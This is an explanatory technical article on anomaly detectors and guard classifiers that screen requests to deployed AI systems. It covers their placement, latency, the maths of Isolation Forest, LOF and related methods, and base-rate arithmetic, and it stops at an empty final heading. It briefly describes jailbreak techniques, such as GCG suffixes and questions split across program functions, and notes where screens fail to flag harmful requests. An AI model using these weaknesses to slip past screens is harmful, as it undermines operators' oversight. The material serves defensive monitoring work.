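# Anomaly Detection on Individual Requests to Deployed AI Systems

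## What a request screen looks at and how it is judged

Anomaly detection finds the observations in a dataset that differ markedly from the rest. Banks use it on card payments and engineers use it on sensor readings, but its use on AI systems is newer. A company that runs a chatbot or sells access to a language model can use it to screen incoming requests. A request is one input to the deployed system, including its text, attached files and metadata. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary requests look like and gives each new request an anomaly score, which is higher the more the request differs from them. The operator picks a threshold and flags every request that scores above it.

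The operator can refuse a flagged request or escalate it, which means sending it to a slower and more accurate check. A detector used for escalation is a first-stage screen: it takes little enough computation to run on every request, and it selects which ones to examine further. Operators mostly hope to find misuse this way, and sometimes requests that the model will get wrong. An anomaly detector measures only how unusual a request is, and only experiments can show how closely that correlates with harm or failure.

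### Origins in intrusion detection

The idea comes from computer security. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that kept a historical profile for each user, compared each new log record with the matching profile, and reported anomalies. The rival approach, misuse detection, compares activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that someone has to write. When Kruegel and Vigna published *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks* in 2003, the signature-based tool Snort devoted 868 of its 1,931 signatures to web attacks, but a general list offers little help with flaws in software that a company has written for itself. Their system learned from a web server's past requests, without labels marking the attacks, and gave each new request an anomaly score. They meant it to supplement signatures. They assumed that attacks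 differ from normal behaviour and that a number can express the difference. The first assumption seems much weaker for AI systems, because people type almost anything into a chatbot, whereas the username field of a login page has a narrow normal range.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI assistant. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the service first checks the message against every policy the shop has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the message fails, the customer gets a preset refusal, and the shop pays for the check but not for the model. If it passes, the model writes an answer and the service checks that too. The service then returns the answer, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the refusal. Blocking at this stage costs the shop more, because it pays for both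 checks and for an answer the customer never sees.

A screen can run before the model, after it or alongside it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts published guardrails (protective checks of this sort) by the same positions, and the software company Writer offers all of them in its product. In OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents, documented in *Guardrails*, a single setting determines whether the input check runs before the model or alongside it. By default the two start together, which keeps the wait short, but the model may use paid-for tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) or run a tool before the check finishes. With the setting reversed, the model waits for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this where starting the model would cost or risk too much. The same document warns that when several agents hand work to one another, input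 checks run only for the first, and it recommends putting further checks right next to any tool that has side effects.

The wait can be short. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) set a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls to its guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a policy. It measured a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 milliseconds at loads between 5 and 50 queries per second. The guard writes a single token, allow or block, so nearly all the time goes into processing the input, and about 93% of that input is a fixed preamble whose computation the server can store and reuse. Wang and colleagues found that most screens placed before the model added negligible delay, and a few saved time because the model doesn't have to process blocked requests. The same guard was always slower when placed after the model.

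Running a guard alongside the model can avoid adding any delay, but it still takes extra computing power. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which tested guards on models that compute on encrypted text, every guard finished before the model had written its 200-token answer, so the user waited no longer, but the guards occupied a second graphics processor.

Some screens use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a request. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that a probe has nothing to read until the model has begun processing the prompt, so it cannot screen requests before they reach a model that another company hosts. It gives typical delays of 45 to 90 milliseconds for probes and 200 to 600 for guard models. *Persona Guardrail* reports a delay of only 20-odd milliseconds, most likely because it uses one-token answers and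 a stored preamble. A small component does not guarantee a small delay. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard built into the model's own computation, traces much of the guard's overhead to repeated launches of tiny operations and to synchronisation between processors. *Trust The Typical* (2026) places its detector within vLLM, a program that many operators use to serve models, where it checks text while the model is still generating.

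It is useful to keep checking once the answer has started, because some jailbreaks are easier to recognize in the answer than in the request. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that a model would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, therefore built a classifier that reads the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches as it appears, always together with the prompt. Hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design that judged prompt and answer separately. That is about half the rate, though an estimate based on only two vulnerabilities is uncertain.

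### What a detector can read

A detector works on numbers, and the choice of numbers limits what it can detect. Surface counts, such as the length of the text or the share of it that is symbols or digits, take the least computation. Kruegel and Vigna used the length of each field and its "character distribution", the relative frequencies of its characters sorted from most to least common. For the string "passwd", that gives 0.33 for the doubled letter and then 0.17 four times. The distribution does not record which letter has which frequency. Normal text produces a gentle decline, padding with one repeated character produces a spike, and random bytes produce a nearly flat line. Shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet does not disguise a string from this measure, because the sorted frequencies stay the same.

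A detector can also count words and short phrases, usually giving rare ones more weight. This makes it sensitive to unfamiliar vocabulary, but it captures little about word order. Embeddings partly fix this weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a separate language model, that places texts of similar meaning close together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) embeds incoming queries and compares them with a pool of past benign ones. It compares a whole window of traffic at a time because it targets customers who copy a model by sending it masses of questions, each of which may look normal.

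Token probabilities measure how predictable a request's wording is. They are usually summarised as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. Wang and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on nine kinds of jailbreak. It flagged 38% of the prompts from an attack called GCG, which appends machine-optimised nonsense to a question, and none from the other eight. Their threshold was lenient, set at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful prompts. A lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks but presumably also flagged more ordinary requests. The pattern still makes sense, because most jailbreaks are readable text.

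Activations carry more information, and whoever runs the model can use them with almost no extra computation because the model already produces them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) fits an Isolation Forest, a tree-based anomaly detector, to signals from inside the model as it processes benign prompts. People who can reach a model only through its public interface cannot use this method.

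Finally, a screen can use metadata, such as the time of the request, the account that sent it, and what that account sent a minute earlier. *A Multi-model Approach to the Detection of Web-based Attacks* (Kruegel, Vigna and Robertson, 2005) added access times and the order of queries to the earlier web detector. Metadata can distinguish requests with identical text, such as a network scan run by a company's hired tester during the agreed week and the same scan run by a stranger a month later.

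### Anomaly detectors, classifiers and rules

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) defines the task as scoring how typical a new input is of a distribution of safe inputs, using samples from that distribution and no unsafe examples. A supervised classifier instead trains on labelled examples of both acceptable and harmful requests. Most guard models and probes are of this second kind, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose training examples follow a written list of principles about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

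A fixed rule does not learn from examples. One of OpenAI's sample rules rejects any tool call whose text contains "sk-", the characters that begin the company's secret access keys. Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do, but it would also reject any call containing the word "risk-free".

An anomaly detector is attractive because nobody has to list the harms in advance. The operator can also set its threshold without harmful examples. In a typical procedure, used in *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, the operator chooses an acceptable share of benign requests to flag, say 1%, scores a collection of benign prompts, and sets the threshold at the score that 99% of them stay below. Kruegel and Vigna used a cruder method, setting the threshold 10% above the highest score seen in training. Both methods let the operator control false alarms without having seen an attack, as long as new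 ordinary traffic resembles the old. Measuring the share of attacks that the detector catches still requires labelled harmful requests, because ordinary requests contain no information about it.

Unusualness, harm and difficulty do not always occur together, as three invented requests show. A knitter pastes in forty rows of a lace pattern, all "k2tog, yo, ssk", and asks where the stitch count goes wrong. The text is unusual whether measured by symbols, vocabulary or perplexity, but it is harmless. Someone else asks for a short, polite email in which a bank's support team invites a customer to confirm a password through a link. This would be a phishing message, but the request looks like ordinary office work. A third person asks which trains from Leeds to York ran late on 3 May 1954. The question is plainly worded and innocent, but a model without access to the records will probably guess.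 A detector that uses only the text would probably flag the knitter's request and pass the other two.

Classifiers have their own characteristic error of flagging harmless requests that sound harmful. This error has little to do with rarity. OR-Bench, a public test set, contains 80,000 such requests. One guard that Wang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 22% of a sample of 1,000.

### Measuring a screen

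Take 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and a screen with its threshold already set. The counts are made up.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the screen flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (40 of 135, or about 30%). Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful (5% in the table), and falls as harmful requests get rarer.

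All three figures change when the threshold moves. To judge the scores themselves, researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 40 × 855 of them, or 72%, the harmful request lies above the threshold and the acceptable one below it, so the order is certainly right. In 10 × 95 of them, or 2%, it is certainly wrong. The table does not show the order of the remaining 26%, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. Likewise, a good AUROC does not show how well a screen performs at the particular threshold an operator can use in practice.

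FPR@95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of harmful requests. With 50 harmful requests, that means catching 48. If that threshold also flags 285 of the 950 acceptable ones, FPR@95 is 30%.

Papers on jailbreaks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer. This rate combines the screen's effect with the model's own refusals. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to an average of 23.7% of attacks with no guard and 23.9% with the perplexity filter. The filter let through 96% of the attacks and the model itself refused most of them, but the 23.9% figure alone might suggest that the filter was moderately effective.

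The false-positive rate an operator can accept depends on what happens to flagged requests. The 10% rate in the table would turn away one honest user in ten if flagged requests were refused, but would only add more second checks if they were escalated. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage passed about a tenth of all traffic to the second. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic after all its checks.

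## How tree-based and density-based detectors compute a score

Once a screen has turned a request into a list of numbers, a detector can treat it as a point in space. Two numbers, such as length and share of symbols, place the request on a plane, while an embedding places it in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The detector compares the request with a reference set, the past requests that define what is ordinary. Below, N is the number of requests in that set and D is the number of dimensions. The methods differ in how they score how far a request is from the reference set, and they can rank the same requests in quite different orders.

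### Isolation Forest

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed a method that cuts the space at random until every point is alone and counts the cuts needed to isolate each one, without measuring distance or density. A point far from the others usually needs only a few cuts.

The isolation forest algorithm draws a small random subsample of the reference set. It picks a random coordinate, then a random cut value between the subsample's smallest and largest values on that coordinate. Points below the cut go to one side and the rest go to the other. It repeats this on each side until every point is alone, which produces a tree. Then it draws a fresh subsample and grows another tree. *IsolationForest* in Weka, a free machine-learning toolkit, grows 100 trees on 256 points each by default.

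To score a request x, the detector drops it through every tree and counts the cuts it passes before reaching the end of a branch. That count is the path length h(x), and E[h(x)] is its average over the trees. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n.

Here n is the number of points in each subsample, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i. c(n) is the average path length in a randomly built search tree with n end points, so dividing by it makes forests with different subsample sizes comparable. *Distance approximation using Isolation Forests* (2019) gives c(n) in a shorter form, 2(H(n) − 1).

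For n = 256, the usual approximation H(i) ≈ ln(i) + 0.577 gives H(255) ≈ 6.118 and c ≈ 12.24 − 1.99 ≈ 10.24, while the exact sum gives c ≈ 10.25. A request with a mean path length of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.24) ≈ 0.71. A mean path length of 10.24 gives a score of exactly 0.5, and a mean path length of 20 gives about 0.26. A request therefore scores near 1 only if one or two cuts isolate it in most trees.

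Trees don't have to grow until every point is isolated. *Distance approximation* describes stopping at the depth of a balanced tree, which is 8 for 256 points, and adding c(n), the expected remaining depth for the n points still together. If ten points share a branch at depth 8, each gets a depth of 8 + c(10), or about 11.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.45.

With a single coordinate, the expected path length in an isolation forest can be computed without growing any trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, proved that the expected path length of a point x is the sum, over all gaps between neighbouring points, of the gap's length divided by the distance from x to the gap's far end. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, interpret each term as the apparent size of the gap as seen from x. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and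 10, the expected path length of 10 is 7/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or 1.34, because the small gaps are far away and add little. The expected path length of 2 is 1 + 1/2 from the gaps on its left plus 1 + 7/8 from those on its right, or 3.38. The anomaly scores are about 0.70 for 10 and 0.40 for 2.

The random cuts make scores noisy. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average path length converges to its expected value as the number of trees grows. Their bound is very loose, requiring about 120,000 trees, each grown on 256 points, to ensure an error below one step with 95% probability. In their experiments, the error fell rapidly between 100 and 1,000 trees. Requests near the threshold may still cross it when an operator refits the forest with a different random seed.

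Small subsamples save time and reduce masking, in which anomalies hide one another by forming a cluster. Suppose a reference set of a million requests contains 1,000 near-identical attack prompts. A random subsample of 256 requests contains an average of about 0.26 of these prompts. Only about 3% of trees are built from a subsample with two or more, so the attack prompts rarely form a cluster.

Isolation Forest has little in common with random forests and boosted trees except the tree structure. As Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a random forest splits data using the feature and cut that best separate labelled classes, whereas an isolation forest uses a random feature and a random cut. Boosted trees also need labels, because each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors on labelled examples. Random forests and boosted trees are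 both supervised classifiers, even when an operator uses them as a first-stage screen.

### Nearest neighbours and Local Outlier Factor

The simplest distance method scores a request by its distance to the k-th closest reference point. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors on text embeddings, uses this version, while Zheng and colleagues average the distances to the k closest points. The operator has to choose k. With k = 1, a single odd request in the reference set makes every similar request look ordinary. A larger k protects against this unless the reference set contains at least k similar odd requests. If it contains the 1,000 near-identical attack prompts described above, another copy scores almost zero for any k up to 1,000.

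Raw distance can also work poorly when ordinary traffic contains both a tight group, such as one-line translation requests, and a loose group, such as long pasted documents. A distance that is normal within the loose group can be unusual near the tight one. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 400 points in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense cluster, and one stray point close to the dense cluster. If the stray point is nearer to the dense cluster than the sparse points are to one another, no single distance limit can flag it without also flagging the sparse points.

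Their remedy, the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), compares a point's density with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each reference point o, find its k-distance, the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Compute the reachability distance from x to each of its neighbours: reach(x, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(x, o)}. This replaces very short distances with the neighbour's k-distance, which smooths out chance variation inside a cluster.
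3. Compute the local reachability density of x, written lrd(x). It is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from x to its k neighbours.
4. Average the neighbours' densities and divide by the density of x: LOF(x) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(x).

A LOF near 1 means that x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a LOF of 3 means that those regions are on average three times as dense as its own. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster of even density have values close to 1, whatever that density is. In data on German football players, their method ranked a goalkeeper as the third most outlying player because he had scored seven goals, which would have been unremarkable for a forward, while no other goalkeeper had scored any.

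The choice of k also determines how large a group of anomalies LOF can find. In one example from the LOF paper, 10 points lie near a group of 35, with 500 more elsewhere. The group of 10 stands out for values of k between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 only from k = 45. The paper reports that a minimum k of 10 to 20 worked well on most of its datasets, and suggests computing LOF over a range of k and keeping the highest value. Exact duplicates cause a separate problem, because a point with at least k identical copies has infinite density. This matters for request screening because many customers send the same template. One fix is to count only neighbours at different locations.

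### Nine points scored three ways

This example uses nine invented requests with two features each. Four form a tight square with corners at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Four more form a loose square with corners at (8,8), (8,14), (14,8) and (14,14). The ninth, P, lies at (3,3), close to the tight square but clearly outside it. The table uses k = 2 for the neighbour methods. The path lengths for Isolation Forest are exact averages over all trees grown on the nine points, and c(9) is 3.66.

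| Point | Mean path | Isolation Forest score | Distance to 2nd neighbour | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 3.81 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | 4.02 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1,1) | 4.29 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P = (3,3) | 3.09 | 0.56 | 3.61 | 3.35 |
| (8,8) | 3.42 | 0.52 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| (8,14) and (14,8) | 2.95 | 0.57 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| (14,14) | 2.68 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

LOF identifies P as the outlier. P's nearest neighbour is (1,1), at a distance of 2.83, and (0,1) and (1,0) tie for second at 3.61, so all three count as neighbours. P's average reachability distance to them is 3.35. Each neighbour's own average is 1, so the density around P is less than a third of the density around its neighbours.

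The four loose points each score 6 on distance to the second neighbour, and P scores 3.61, so any threshold that flags P also flags them.

Isolation Forest gives its highest score to (14,14), the outermost corner of the loose square. A single cut between 8 and 14 on either coordinate leaves only one other point on the same side. P gets the fourth-highest score, although anyone looking at the map would probably pick it out first. It lies between the two groups, so isolating it usually takes cuts on both sides.

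Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in one dimension. For Isolation Forest to detect a lone point in the middle of the data, the gap on each side must grow with the square root of the number of ordinary points, and be larger still if their spacing is uneven. The nearest-neighbour method needs a gap that depends on k and on how uneven the spacing is, but not on the number of points. Isolation Forest has an advantage with small clusters at the edge of the data because it can detect them without any setting to adjust, though the required gap grows with the square of the cluster's size. The nearest-neighbour method detects such a cluster only if k is larger than the number of points in it.

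These scores treat P as part of the reference set. A screen is usually applied to new requests, and the disagreement is larger there. If the forest grows only on the other eight points, no cut separates P from both squares, so P ends up in the same branch as (1,1) or (8,8), its nearest corners. Its mean path rises to 3.45 and its score falls to 0.50, which is average. The ordinary point (0,0) has a slightly shorter path in that forest. The two neighbour methods give P the same scores as before because they never counted P as its own neighbour.

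The same thing happens outside the range of the data. A forest grown on the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives new values of 10 and 1,000 the same expected path length as 3, 1.83, because all its cuts fall between 0 and 3. An extreme request therefore can't score higher than the most extreme ordinary one, whereas scores from the distance methods have no such limit.

### Fitted distributions and boundaries

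Other detectors summarise the reference set with a fitted shape. The simplest uses its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a D × D table recording how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of a request is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean in standard deviations, taking correlations between features into account. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The points (2,2) and (2,−2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94. The second point scores higher because the two features usually rise and fall together, and in that point they have opposite signs.

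One mean and one covariance matrix describe a single cluster, but request traffic rarely forms a single cluster. When fitted to the nine points above, this method gives P the lowest distance, 0.47, because P lies near the middle of the points. It gives the highest distance, 2.35, to (8,14) and (14,8), which are farthest from the diagonal.

A Gaussian mixture uses several clouds. It models the probability density as

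p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

where each N is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own mean and covariance, and the weights π add up to 1. The usual fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess. It estimates how likely each component is to have produced each reference point, uses those probabilities to recompute the means, covariances and weights, and repeats until the values settle. The anomaly score is −log p(x). Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, use a variant that returns the Mahalanobis distance to the most likely component, and they choose the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

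Fitted without P and with one component for each square, this variant gives P a distance of 3.77 and every other point 1.41. It agrees with LOF here only because the number of components matches the number of groups. In real traffic the number of groups isn't known, and a poor choice can make one component cover two groups and the empty space between them.

The one-class support vector machine looks for a boundary around the reference set. *Text-ADBench* summarises the idea: a kernel, a function that measures similarity, maps the data into a space with many more dimensions, and the algorithm finds the flat surface there that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. A common kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After fitting, the anomaly score is

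ρ − (α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + …).

The fitting step chooses the weights α and the offset ρ. Most weights are zero, and the reference points with positive weights are the support vectors. A request with a positive score lies outside the boundary. The operator sets ν, which is both the maximum share of reference points that can fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that become support vectors. The other parameter, γ, controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual past requests, and if it is too small, the boundary encloses one loose region. Very distant requests all score close to ρ, so this method's scores also have a ceiling.

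### Storage, speed and updating

The table lists the computational complexity of the basic version of each method. For Isolation Forest, t is the number of trees and n is the subsample size.

| Method | What the operator stores | Work to score one request | Updating when traffic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | t trees of at most 2n − 1 nodes | t short paths, whatever N and D are | Grow new trees and drop old ones |
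| Nearest neighbours | All N × D numbers | About N × D operations | Add or delete points |
| LOF | N × D numbers, plus a k-distance and density per point | About N × D operations | Recompute the values of affected points |
| Mahalanobis distance | D numbers for the mean and D² for the inverse covariance | About D² operations | Update running totals, then invert again |
| Gaussian mixture with K components | K means, matrices and weights | About K × D² operations | Refit, starting from the old values |
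| One-class support vector machine | The support vectors, at least a share ν of N | About D operations per support vector | Solve the fitting problem again |

For a reference set of one million requests with 768-dimensional embeddings, an Isolation Forest with default settings has at most 51,100 nodes, which fit in under a megabyte at 16 bytes each. Scoring a request takes at most 800 comparisons if the trees stop at depth 8. On the same set, nearest neighbours needs about 3 gigabytes to store the embeddings at standard precision, and comparing a request with all of them takes about 768 million multiplications. Mahalanobis distance stores about 590,000 numbers and takes about as many multiplications. A one-class support vector machine with ν set to 1% stores at least 10,000 embeddings. Every method also requires the same computation to embed the request, which may well exceed the computation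 for the faster scores.

An index, a data structure that rules out most reference points without examining them, can speed up neighbour searches. Breunig and colleagues say that a search takes constant time with a grid in low dimensions and time proportional to log N with a tree-shaped index in medium dimensions. For extremely high dimensions, they use a full scan. In their experiments, the index worked very well with 2 and 5 dimensions, but its performance degraded with 10 and 20. Operators with large sets of embeddings therefore tend to use approximate indexes, which are much faster but sometimes miss a true neighbour.

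Fitting LOF requires a neighbour search for each of the N reference points, which takes time proportional to N² with full scans. Building a covariance matrix for D features takes about N × D² operations, and inverting it takes about D³. Fitting Isolation Forest with default settings uses at most 25,600 sampled requests, however large the reference set is.

That small sample also makes the forest easy to refresh when customers' habits change. An operator can regrow it every night or replace a few trees at a time. Cortes's (2024) manual for an isolation-forest package lists a function for adding a tree, and Szalai and Horváth name two variants designed for streams of data, BWOAIF and IForestASD. Nearest neighbours is easier still, because the operator only adds new requests and deletes old ones. LOF needs more updating, because a new point can shorten the k-distances of points around it, which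 changes the densities of their neighbours and then the LOF values of points farther out. Updating a running mean and covariance takes about D² operations per request, but the operator has to invert the covariance matrix again before the change affects any scores.

Updating any of these detectors shifts its scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold. Switching to a new embedding model requires a complete refit, because the coordinates of the old and new embeddings are unrelated.

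### Why embeddings cause trouble

Each cut in an Isolation Forest uses one coordinate, so a tree that stops at depth 8 scores a request on at most 8 of its 768 coordinates. This can work when a single coordinate is enough to reveal an anomaly, and Liu and colleagues reported good results on high-dimensional data with many irrelevant attributes. But meaning in an embedding usually depends on many coordinates together. Suppose a request lies 5 standard deviations from the average along a direction that weights all 768 coordinates equally. On each coordinate it differs by only 5/√768, or 0.18 standard deviations, so no single cut is likely to separate it from other requests.

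Cuts along one coordinate also miss some anomalies in low dimensions. For example, if ordinary requests are either short with few symbols or long with many, a short request full of symbols is unusual, but its length matches the first group and its symbol count matches the second. Cao, Xiang and colleagues note that cuts parallel to the axes obscure anomalies that line up with normal clusters in this way.

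Extended Isolation Forest uses cuts at random angles instead. According to *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), this isolates points near slanted boundaries in fewer cuts and makes the method particularly effective for high-dimensional data whose features depend on one another. Random angles do not solve the dilution problem in general. If the data varies equally in all directions, those 5 standard deviations also shrink to only about 0.18 along a random direction in 768 dimensions.

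*Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses spheres instead of cuts. The method draws a small random set of reference points and surrounds each with a sphere that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the set, so spheres are small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. It repeats this with many random sets. The score is the share of sets in which the request falls outside every sphere, so a request outside the spheres in 37 of 100 sets scores 0.37. The method uses all coordinates at once and stores only one bit per set for each request. It beat 11 other detectors on seven text datasets, but it depends on distances and so has the same problems as other distance-based detectors.

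Distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions increases. For two random points whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, the average distance in two dimensions is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.93. In 768 dimensions, the average is about 39 and the standard deviation about 1. Among a million such points, the nearest to a typical point would be about 35 away and the farthest about 43. The k-th neighbour is then hardly closer than any other point, and LOF compares densities that are nearly equal. The effect is weaker in real embeddings because their coordinates are correlated, so the data effectively occupies fewer dimensions. How much it matters depends on the embedding model and the traffic.

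Mahalanobis distance is unreliable when its covariance estimate is unstable. A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the reference set contains at least 769 requests. If every direction truly has variance 1, random-matrix theory shows that an estimate from 3,072 requests, four per dimension, would still contain directions with apparent variances from about 0.25 to 2.25. The inverse would then give some directions about nine times the weight of others because of sampling noise alone. The estimate improves slowly with more data, and 100 requests per dimension would narrow the range to about 0.81 to 1.21. A Gaussian mixture has less data for each estimate because it needs a separate matrix for each component. Operators can limit the error by reducing the number of dimensions first, or by pulling the estimated variances towards their average.

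Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 detectors on image and text embeddings, using 20 combinations of data source and embedding model. Their own detector, which measures how much each point adds to the dataset's diversity, had the best average rank, 2.35. The Gaussian mixture averaged 3.80, nearest neighbours 4.05, LOF 6.25 and Isolation Forest 9.20. On all ten text combinations, the mixture, nearest neighbours and LOF had a higher AUROC than Isolation Forest. For example, on news articles embedded with the language model RoBERTa, nearest neighbours reached 0.850 and Isolation Forest 0.677. On these text embeddings, the crowding of distances and the noisy covariances evidently did less harm than Isolation Forest's use of one coordinate at a time.

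LOF's performance varied widely across datasets. It had the highest AUROC of the 12 detectors, 0.725, on news articles embedded with another language model, BERT, but scored only 0.519 on one set of image embeddings where Isolation Forest scored 0.876. Pasarkar and Dieng point out that anomalies can form neighbourhoods of their own, so a method based on local density may score them as typical. They fitted every detector to data that already contained the anomalies, which is harder than fitting to clean past traffic. On film reviews, no detector exceeded 0.54 with either embedding model.

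## What theory says about rarity, harm and false alarms

### The base rate

When harm is very rare, even a good detector can have very low precision. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 ordinary records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 ordinary records, only about 2% would be real.

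Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A screen with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 95 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Acceptable requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
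| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Catching all 100 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate would raise the screen's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a screen is useful either, because one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of requests correctly.

Precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic unless the base rates match. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises public time series test sets for having unrealistic base rates. In some of them, a single anomalous stretch makes up more than half of the test data, whereas in most real settings the chance of an anomaly is barely above zero.

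At 0.9% precision, refusing every flagged request would turn away about 10,000 honest users a day. Having people review the requests instead, at two minutes each, would take about 336 hours of work a day, or 42 eight-hour shifts. The reviewers might also stop paying attention. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

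An automatic second check avoids the problem of reviewer fatigue. If the screen has a 1% false-positive rate, the second check would examine 10,094 requests, about 1% of the traffic. If it takes 50 times as much computation per request as the screen, running both would take about 1.5 million units a day, compared with 50 million for running the second check on everything. Its task is also easier because harmful requests are 94 times more common among the requests it examines than in the full traffic. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 86 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones, for a precision of 46%. This assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, which may be optimistic. It also cannot catch the five harmful requests that the screen missed.

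### Why low density does not imply harm

The calculation above takes recall and the false-positive rate as given. Whether an anomaly detector can reach good values of both depends on where harmful requests lie relative to ordinary ones. Let p(x) be the density of acceptable requests at point x, q(x) the density of harmful requests there, and π the base rate. By Bayes' theorem,

P(harmful | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

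An anomaly detector fitted on ordinary requests estimates their density, p, but provides no information about q, the density of harmful requests. Ranking requests by how low p is gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm if, for example, harmful requests are spread evenly over the whole space, so that q is constant. But people who misuse a model usually want something specific, so their requests tend to cluster, and some of the clusters lie in the middle of ordinary traffic.

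Suppose 1% of acceptable requests ask for short business emails and 0.01% ask about knitting patterns. Suppose also that 20 of the day's 100 harmful requests ask for phishing emails that read like business emails, and none mention knitting. The email region then contains 9,999 acceptable requests and 20 harmful ones, so a request there is about 20 times as likely to be harmful as the average request. The knitting region contains about 100 requests, all acceptable. A density-based screen still gives the knitting requests higher scores. More data would not correct this, because the screen's estimate of p is already correct.

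### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

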